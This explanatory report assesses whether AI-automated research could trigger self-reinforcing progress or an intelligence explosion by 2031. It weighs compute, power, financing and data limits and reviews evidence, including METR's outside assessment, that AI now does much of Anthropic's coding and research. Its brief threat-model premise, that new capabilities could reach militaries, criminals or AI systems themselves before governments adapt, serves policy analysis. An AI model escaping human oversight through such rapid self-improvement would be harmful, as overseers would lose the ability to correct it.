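# Whether scaling could make AI progress self-reinforcing by 2031, and how national security planners should respond

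## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build better AI. Companies that develop AI already use their own models to write code, run experiments and check results for the next generation of models. If each new model speeds up the work on its successor, progress could reinforce itself. Some researchers think this could lead to an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Others expect the extra speed to fade as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

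### The claim as defence planners meet it

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, a US research organisation that advises on public policy and defence, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked what the US government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could do the work of one million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He dealt mainly with security problems, including how such a model could be used in cyber attack and defence. But programming is also a large part of building AI, so the company could use the model to help develop its successor.

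Nobody knows how close such a model is. RAND frames the question around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes an "unknown, potentially unknowable threshold" that leading companies may or may not cross.

A company might spend a very large sum training one model and get a model hardly better than the last, or one good enough at AI research to speed up everything the company does next. If the threshold is unknowable, the company's own staff might not know which to expect until they had tested the finished model. Governments would find out even later because, as Mitre pointed out, they are not developing the technology.

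None of this makes self-improvement likely. Mitre and Predd plan for AGI because they think assuming it won't arrive is the more dangerous mistake, one that would leave the country "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". Their argument rests on the size of the stakes and includes no estimate of probability. The feedback loop also requires less than AGI, since a model could be excellent at AI research and still be poor at diplomacy or surgery.

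### How companies build a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time until the model does better at some task.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very rapid AI progress, describes a model that learns to predict roughly an internet's worth of text and gains a vast amount of knowledge in the process, because knowledge helps with prediction. Developers then train the model to respond to instructions.

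The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers give the model problems, let it make many attempts, and adjust it so that the kinds of attempt that succeeded become more likely. This suits mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. Chan and colleagues caution that progress in fields such as biology might have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

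AI companies also do a great deal of other work around these stages. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Many of the experiments are small training runs that test an idea before the company commits to a full-sized run, which can take three months or more. Once training ends, staff evaluate the model on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and look for dangerous abilities. The company can then use the model internally, often before releasing it to the public, and at that point the model starts helping to develop its successor.

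Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, rather than for the final training run or for serving customers. Both rely on the same chips, so a company that uses more of them for one has fewer for the other.

Algorithmic progress means better methods, data and code, which give the same capability for less compute or more capability for the same compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year on average. The figure covers one fairly low level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would also consider what models can do in practice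 and whether the savings depend on model size.

Scaling means improving AI by using more training compute, data and money. It includes using more compute for reinforcement learning and for letting a finished model work longer on a problem. The effects of scaling and algorithmic progress multiply, so a company that doubles both its training compute and the efficiency of its methods gets the effect of four times the compute.

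### Good's argument and the gap in it

Chan and colleagues trace the idea of machines that design ever better machines to Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* of 1951. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in an essay that later writers date to 1965 or 1966. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the central passage, which runs in four steps:

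1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step is reasonable. If people managed to design the first such machine, a better designer should be able to improve on their work. The fourth step is the problem, because an explosion needs a long chain of improvements, not just one, and the gains along the chain must not shrink too quickly.

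Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability. The successor's own design adds 5 points, the next adds 2.5, and so on. Improvement never stops, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Something like this happens in many fields, because researchers make the easy improvements first. Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken substantially more research labour over time. Each machine in Good's chain is a better designer than the one before but also faces a harder design problem, and his premises do not establish whether ability or difficulty grows faster.

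In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This thesis makes Good's conclusion much easier to reach. But it is a claim about how research works, and only evidence about research can support it, so Good's word "unquestionably" was too strong.

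Present-day versions of the argument require only AI that is good at AI research, a much lower bar than Good's machine that outdoes people at everything intellectual. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate this research before most other work, because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is an area where the companies have unmatched data. The loop could therefore start gradually, with people and AI sharing the work. This makes the modern claim easier to believe than the original, but it also makes the start harder to spot, because it may not coincide with the arrival of any single machine.

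### Four meanings of the same phrase

Writers often mean different things by "recursive self-improvement", though METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that everyone uses the phrase for some process in which a model's capabilities feed back into improving models. Four ideas need separate names.

In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement means any feedback in which AI helps to improve AI. Ord uses the term for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Axios' news column *Behind the Curtain* (May 2026) similarly applied it to early signs that AI was helping to speed up AI research. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way. But this definition excludes very little, since most technologies arguably have some feedback of this kind, as Cunningham and colleagues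 observe. It still works well as the default meaning, provided that stronger claims have their own names.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim. It means that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Suppose a company freezes its staff numbers and its stock of chips. If the efficiency of its algorithms rises by 10%, 11% and then 12% in successive months, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If the monthly gains shrink instead, there is feedback, but it is too weak to sustain the acceleration. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts today's feedback below the necessary level, though they think it has been getting stronger.

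A third use of the phrase refers to growth that is faster than exponential. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time, whereas in faster growth the doublings get shorter. Ord shows that this can happen in two ways. If doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and keep halving, an unlimited number of them fits into 24 months, and the curve rises towards infinity as that date approaches. If they take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3 (12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4), and so on, growth still overtakes any exponential eventually, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite.

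Writers use the term "intelligence explosion" in both senses. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress fit into months. The looser definition is more useful for policy. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes in literal infinity. When a model's curve reaches infinity at a certain date, he takes it as a sign that some limit must apply before then.

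Faster-than-exponential growth refers to the shape of a curve, whereas self-sustaining acceleration refers to what is driving it. A company could produce the same curve without any help from AI by hiring people and buying chips at an ever faster rate. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, concludes more generally that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Plentiful money and compute can produce fast progress without such a loop, and a loop that has only just become self-amplifying can look like ordinary acceleration. Officials who watch only benchmark scores could therefore raise a false alarm or fail to notice a self-amplifying loop.

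The remaining meaning is that an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this. Clark, a co-author, has since called it the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the gains compound.

Autonomy concerns who does the work, and it need not speed up progress. If an AI system designed its successor unaided but took as long as the human team did and achieved the same modest gain, it would meet Anthropic's definition, but progress would be no faster than before. Progress can also accelerate without full autonomy. Anthropic argues that even if people still chose the research directions, each would direct far more work than before, and progress would still compound. Cunningham and colleagues find that some writers treat full automation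 as enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which is the same leap Good makes in his fourth step.

### Software loops and hardware loops

What the AI improves also matters. In a software-driven loop, AI improves the algorithms, data, code and working methods of AI research, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. In a hardware-driven loop, AI improves the chips or helps industry make more of them.

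Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. This difference in speed is the main reason recent work concentrates on software.

A fixed stock of chips could support a growing AI research workforce if models become more efficient. If a new method halves the computation that a model needs for a given job, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, and those copies can look for further savings. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced AI within months, even with fixed computing power. They also identify two major obstacles. Limited compute restricts how many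 experiments can run in parallel, and each new generation could take months to train.

Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which better AI raises economic output, and the higher output pays for more chips and data. The time it takes to build things delays both this loop and the hardware loop.

Governments and other outsiders might see very little of a software-driven loop, because it could run in existing buildings on chips the company already owns. Expansion that requires new chip factories, power lines and data centres is hard to hide.

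### Three hard cases

The table applies the four meanings to three cases, because definitions that seem clear in the abstract can diverge in practice. The reasons for each result follow.

| Case | Any feedback | Self-sustaining acceleration | Faster-than-exponential growth | Autonomous design of a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps to design chips | Yes | Depends on whether chip-making counts as part of the loop | Possible, but slow to appear | No |
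| AI writes most of a company's code, but progress keeps its old pace | Probably | No | No | No |
| Progress doubles in speed, then levels off | Yes, if AI caused the change | At most during the rise | Only during the rise | Not necessarily |

#### Example: AI that helps to design chips

Suppose an engineer uses an AI model to lay out a new chip. Three years later, data centres use that chip to train a better model, which helps engineers design the next chip. This feedback is slow, and it is not new, because engineers were using computers to design better computers long before today's models existed.

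This case exposes a problem with the test for self-sustaining acceleration, which holds outside inputs fixed and usually counts compute among them. Holding the supply of compute fixed rules out the hardware loop from the start. To judge this loop fairly, an analyst has to treat chip-making as part of the system and hold fixed only what lies outside it, such as human labour. Two analysts could disagree about the same industry simply because they drew this boundary in different places.

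#### Example: AI writes most of the code, but progress keeps its old pace

Anthropic's figures show how quickly the first half of this case can come about. By May 2026 its model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code that the company was adding to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. (The second half of the case does not describe the field as Anthropic sees it. The company reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.)

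If progress did keep its old pace, at least two explanations would be possible. One is that writing code was never what held the company back, and its staff might now be waiting for code review or for chips to run experiments. Burtsev's model includes a term for this, the fraction of a potential gain that survives the whole development process and reaches the next system. The other explanation is that research has become harder, and progress would have slowed without AI's help.

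Review and rising difficulty could each produce the flat trend an outsider would see, and the share of code that AI writes cannot show which is the obstacle. If it is review, a company that automates review could see a sudden burst of progress, whereas if it is rising difficulty, more automation might only keep the pace from falling.

#### Example: progress doubles in speed, then levels off

Ord's broad definition covers a case in which a company's models begin to help with research, its rate of progress doubles over a year, and the rate then stays at that level. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They stress that an acceleration that is self-sustaining at one moment may not last, because the strength of the feedback can change. In Burtsev's model, acceleration is also temporary when the opportunities within one approach to AI begin to run out and no new approach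 replaces it.

Two years of AI progress would take one year. That is much slower than an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress would take months. It would still matter to a defence ministry, because a programme that counted on four years of warning before a new capability arrived would have two. While progress was still speeding up, nobody could tell from the curve alone whether it was about to level off.

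### The argument in five premises

The case that national security planners have to assess covers the period from December 2026 to the end of 2031. It has five premises:

1. Scaling continues. Companies can still find the compute, money, power and data to build markedly better models.
2. Scaling yields AI that can do AI research. Together with algorithmic progress, it produces models that can take over most or all of the work of building their successors.
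3. The feedback outruns diminishing returns. Each improvement adds enough research capacity to more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next one. In the standard growth model, this means returns to research effort (r) above 1.
4. No bottleneck stops it. Shortages of research compute or data, tasks that AI cannot do, and the time that training takes may slow the loop, but they do not halt it early on.
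5. States would be affected before they could adapt. New capabilities would reach militaries, criminals or the AI systems themselves faster than governments could build defences, pass laws or reach agreements.

If all five hold, an intelligence explosion could begin within the period, and governments would have to make their main preparations beforehand.

Some versions of the worry depend less than others on particular premises. Continued scaling matters most for reaching automated research; a software-driven loop, once started, could run for a time on existing chips. The claim that states would be affected before they could adapt does not depend on an explosion. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and that, as a result, the hard part of cyber defence is now patching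 flaws quickly enough. Chan and colleagues give a biological example. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture each dose of vaccine and give it to a patient.

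## Whether compute, money, power and data can keep growing until 2031

AI companies have expanded their computing power very quickly since 2020, and the first premise requires that expansion to continue for five more years. It probably will, but more slowly, because the largest training runs have been growing faster than the world's supply of chips.

### Growth rates and what they imply

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020 (*Trends in AI*, updated November 2026). The table extends this trend and three related ones for five more years.

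| Input | Growth per year | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 times | About 3,100 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | About 525 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | About 100 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | About 7 times |

Rising budgets and better chips explain the growth in training compute, since 3.5 times the money at 1.49 times the performance per dollar gives 5.2 times the compute. But the annual growth factor for the largest runs is twice that for chip sales. If both trends held for five years, the largest run's share of new computing power would be 32 times what it is now.

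Companies could also take a larger share of the supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Taking all of it would multiply their compute once, by 5 at most. Combined with a hundredfold rise in supply, that would give them up to 500 times as much compute, well short of the 3,100 times that fivefold annual growth would require. To close the gap, they would have to move chips from experiments and customers to the largest training run. Fivefold growth every year until the end of 2031 therefore looks unlikely.

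Epoch AI itself is more optimistic and expects its trends to continue through 2030. Faster chip production could make that possible, but Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so a large acceleration in production would require dramatic changes in the economy. Recent figures show no such acceleration. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that new computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown, which may only be a lull between chip generations.

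### Chips, power and building time

In 2025 the tightest constraints were in chip production. They included advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Output has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (TPUs), shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

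Electricity supply is harder to expand. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), which reports on a study by the International Energy Agency (IEA), describes power grids rather than chips as the real bottleneck. The IEA expects about $4 trillion of spending and counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. The extra demand would be comparable to Great Britain's electricity use.

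A doubling of power demand is hard to reconcile with the trend in chips. At 2.5-fold a year, computing power grows about 39-fold in four years. If power demand only doubled in that time, each watt would have to do about 20 times as much computing, whereas performance per dollar would rise only fivefold at its recent rate. Either data centres will need far more electricity than the IEA expects, or growth in computing power will slow well below its present rate. The Information cites a much higher forecast by the consultancy McKinsey of 156 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030, at a cost of nearly $7 trillion.

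A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must already have started or planned most of what they will use in 2028. The largest known site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit). Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much in 14 months. The capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate it would quadruple over the same 14 months. Unannounced sites could make up the difference, and companies can spread a training run over several sites, but the known plans suggest slower growth.

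Power therefore looks likely to be the first physical constraint to limit scaling, perhaps from about 2028. A chipmaker with enough orders can add production lines, but a data-centre company cannot buy a grid connection that nobody has built, and it may also face local opposition. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, describes state and local governments fighting new data centres.

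### Money, and how a crash would reach training budgets

The Information names capital as the main bottleneck, ahead of compute. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, an annual bill of $40 billion would pass $10 trillion by late 2030, roughly a third of what the US economy produces in a year. Growth in spending therefore has to slow before 2031, either gradually or in a crash.

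So far, companies have been able to build much more than they could pay for themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. Investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them for five years to Anthropic, whose payments repay the loans. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers most of any shortfall on $30 billion of this debt. Investors demanded 8.5% interest on the $4.5 billion without this protection, against 5.75% on most of the rest. Five data-centre projects borrowed a further $15.2 billion, with similar support from Google.

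Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the first limit on compute, at least in the near term. Investors had arranged much of this lending before Anthropic's revenue began to grow rapidly, which supports that conclusion. There was more reason to doubt it the following autumn.

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Fortune reported the figures in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form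 of debt that can turn into shares. The spending commitments are the bigger concern because they equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic needs several more years of fast growth to meet them comfortably.

The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026).

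A fall in share prices would affect training budgets through borrowing and the companies' own need for cash, but it would not remove chips already in data centres.

New borrowing would become more expensive, especially if investors began to doubt the suppliers whose promises back the loans. Existing deals would mostly continue. Investors in Anthropic's chip deal release their money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The loss of capacity would appear about two years after the shock, when the data centres that failed to get finance would have opened.

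The need for cash could affect research much sooner. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. They owe the lease payments regardless of demand. A company short of money can move chips from research to serving paying customers within weeks or months. Anthropic would have a lot of research compute to move. It spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, according to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*.

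Such a switch raises money only while customers want more than the company can supply, as they did in the first half of 2026. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that the price of renting chips rose 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. If demand collapsed, serving customers would no longer be a better use of research chips and compute would become cheap, so companies that survived might do more research than before.

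Governments might have to intervene if a major AI provider were failing. CNAS notes that suppliers are financing their own customers, which can concentrate the market. It warns that a provider that became too big to fail could erode the government's power to protect national security. A defence ministry that relied on one company's models would have a strong reason to rescue it and little leverage over the terms.

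### When internet text runs short

Pretraining relies on human writing, and Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will no longer add new text fast enough to sustain even today's pace of progress. Expert demonstrations cannot make up for the shortage of new text indefinitely, because people may struggle to produce useful examples for a model that is better than they are.

Developers are replacing some of this material with synthetic data, which models generate, and with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

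This turns part of the data problem into a compute problem, since every attempt takes chip time, which is becoming more plentiful. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The method suits AI research unusually well because an agent can change training code, run it and see whether the result improves. A shortage of text should therefore hold back AI research less than fields where tests are slow.

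Pretraining has not stalled yet, either. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that the prediction error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Results on one company's code are weak evidence about the supply of ordinary prose, but they count against the idea that pretraining has run out of improvements.

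### Why training runs will stop getting longer

Developers have also gained compute by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of the largest runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and that longer runs have supplied about a third of all scaling since 2018. Developers cannot keep extending runs much further, because a very long run ends up using outdated methods and chips.

Suppose a company wants the best model it can train by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more training time, but starting later lets it use better algorithms and hardware. If these improve together at a continuous rate g per year, the value of a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months.

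On current trends, the largest runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Companies would then need more chips in parallel to keep training compute growing at the same rate. The formula also implies that the best run length shrinks as research speeds up, and would fall to under six months if algorithms improved sixfold a year. AI that sped up algorithmic progress would therefore give companies a reason to train new generations of models more often.

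### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a METR paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), models how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human expert) that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. Both compute and time horizons grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, a longer horizon requires more training compute or better algorithms, and better algorithms require more compute for experiments. As a result, if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

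The paper then applies OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that case, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend would suggest. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models in which every size is trained in nearly the same way. Time horizon rose with compute about as predicted but levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

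The dates are probably too late. They are based on horizons that doubled every seven months, and Anthropic now reports a doubling about every four months. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The model also assumes that adding researchers, human or AI, improves algorithms only if they also get more compute, which rules out a software-driven loop. A slowdown in 2028 would matter a great deal if AI could not yet do most research, and perhaps much less if it could.

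### What more compute buys

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, suggests in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the size of the largest training run, the focus of most discussion of scaling, has recently mattered less than outsiders assumed. He writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Many used far fewer, according to comments by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

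A training run of 10^26 operations is now modest by industry standards. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that in practice. About 30,000 H100s, or 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2, could finish such a run in three months. Anthropic could therefore train a much larger model on existing hardware if it thought this was the best use of the chips. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. The most recent years of Epoch AI's fivefold trend may contain the same error, because outsiders often have to estimate figures that companies do not publish.

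Outside estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5-fold, and Cunningham and colleagues get 2.5-fold using a GPT-2 measure. If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms account for a little over half of the combined growth on the highest estimate and just over a third on the lowest, so they don't dominate on either. Kaplan's account fits better if compute per model at Anthropic has grown more slowly than the industry trend, as his figures suggest.

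Algorithmic progress is also hard to separate from compute. Earlier research estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important innovations on small models, added estimates from other studies, and could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with the amount of compute, so a developer limited to small models would have seen much less progress. If future discoveries work the same way, slower growth in compute would also reduce the gains from better algorithms. The recent Claude models are a partial counterexample because they improved without very large training runs.

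Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The figure of 10^26 operations covers a single training run and excludes the experiments that produced its methods. Those experiments need chips, as do the AI systems that increasingly carry them out. Todd estimates that one H100 can run about ten AI workers with GPT-5's abilities. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for some 17 million such workers if it used the chips for nothing else. Chan and colleagues similarly calculate that one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once models reach that level at today's running costs.

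Scaling may contribute more to the feedback loop by providing compute for experiments and for AI systems that do research than by directly making models more capable. The largest training run could stop growing in 2028 while the compute available for research kept rising. A financing crash might weaken the loop more by pushing companies to move chips from research to serving paying customers than by stopping a record-sized training run.

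## How much of AI research is already done by AI

The second premise is that scaling, together with algorithmic progress, will produce models that can take over most or all of AI research. The evidence covers three quantities: how much of the work AI does, how much more each staff member achieves with it, and how fast the resulting models improve. AI's share of the coding can rise substantially without the next model arriving much sooner, for instance if researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

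Most of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, and other companies may be ahead of it or behind.

### AI's share of the work

By Anthropic's count, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code by May 2026. This figure is conservative because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work, and the lines not credited to Claude include files that software generates automatically. The company's leaders, who also count scripts and experimental code, put the share at 90% or more.

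The share of research work that Claude does with only high-level supervision is closer to what the second premise requires. Anthropic put it at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

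Such forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the two figures rises by five percentage points a month and reaches 100% around November 2027. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through them would be above 90% in January 2027. AI's share of the work could also grow more slowly than either curve predicts, because companies are likely to hand over the easiest research first. Doing a quarter of the work also does not necessarily produce a quarter of the progress, since a few decisions about how to train a model can matter more than hundreds of routine experiments.

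### Why code volume overstates productivity

The eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic overstates the gain in useful work, partly because some of the extra code is for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presumably would never have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

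Writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Suppose it takes 40% of an engineer's week and AI reduces that time to nothing. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the engineer can do at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as much work.

The gain is larger if plentiful code can replace some of the other work, for example by letting a researcher test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Economists often model this by making output proportional to code^s × other work^(1−s), where s reflects the importance of code. If s is one third, eight times the code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa similarly argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone more than double the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic.

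More code also means more to review, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. It now has an automated reviewer, which would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. Code that passes automatic tests may still not be good enough to use. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly equal to it by May 2026.

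In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

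METR had criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

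### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside measurement of how much AI R&D has sped up at a leading company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

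METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
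|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old pace, making nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been more capable than they scored, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

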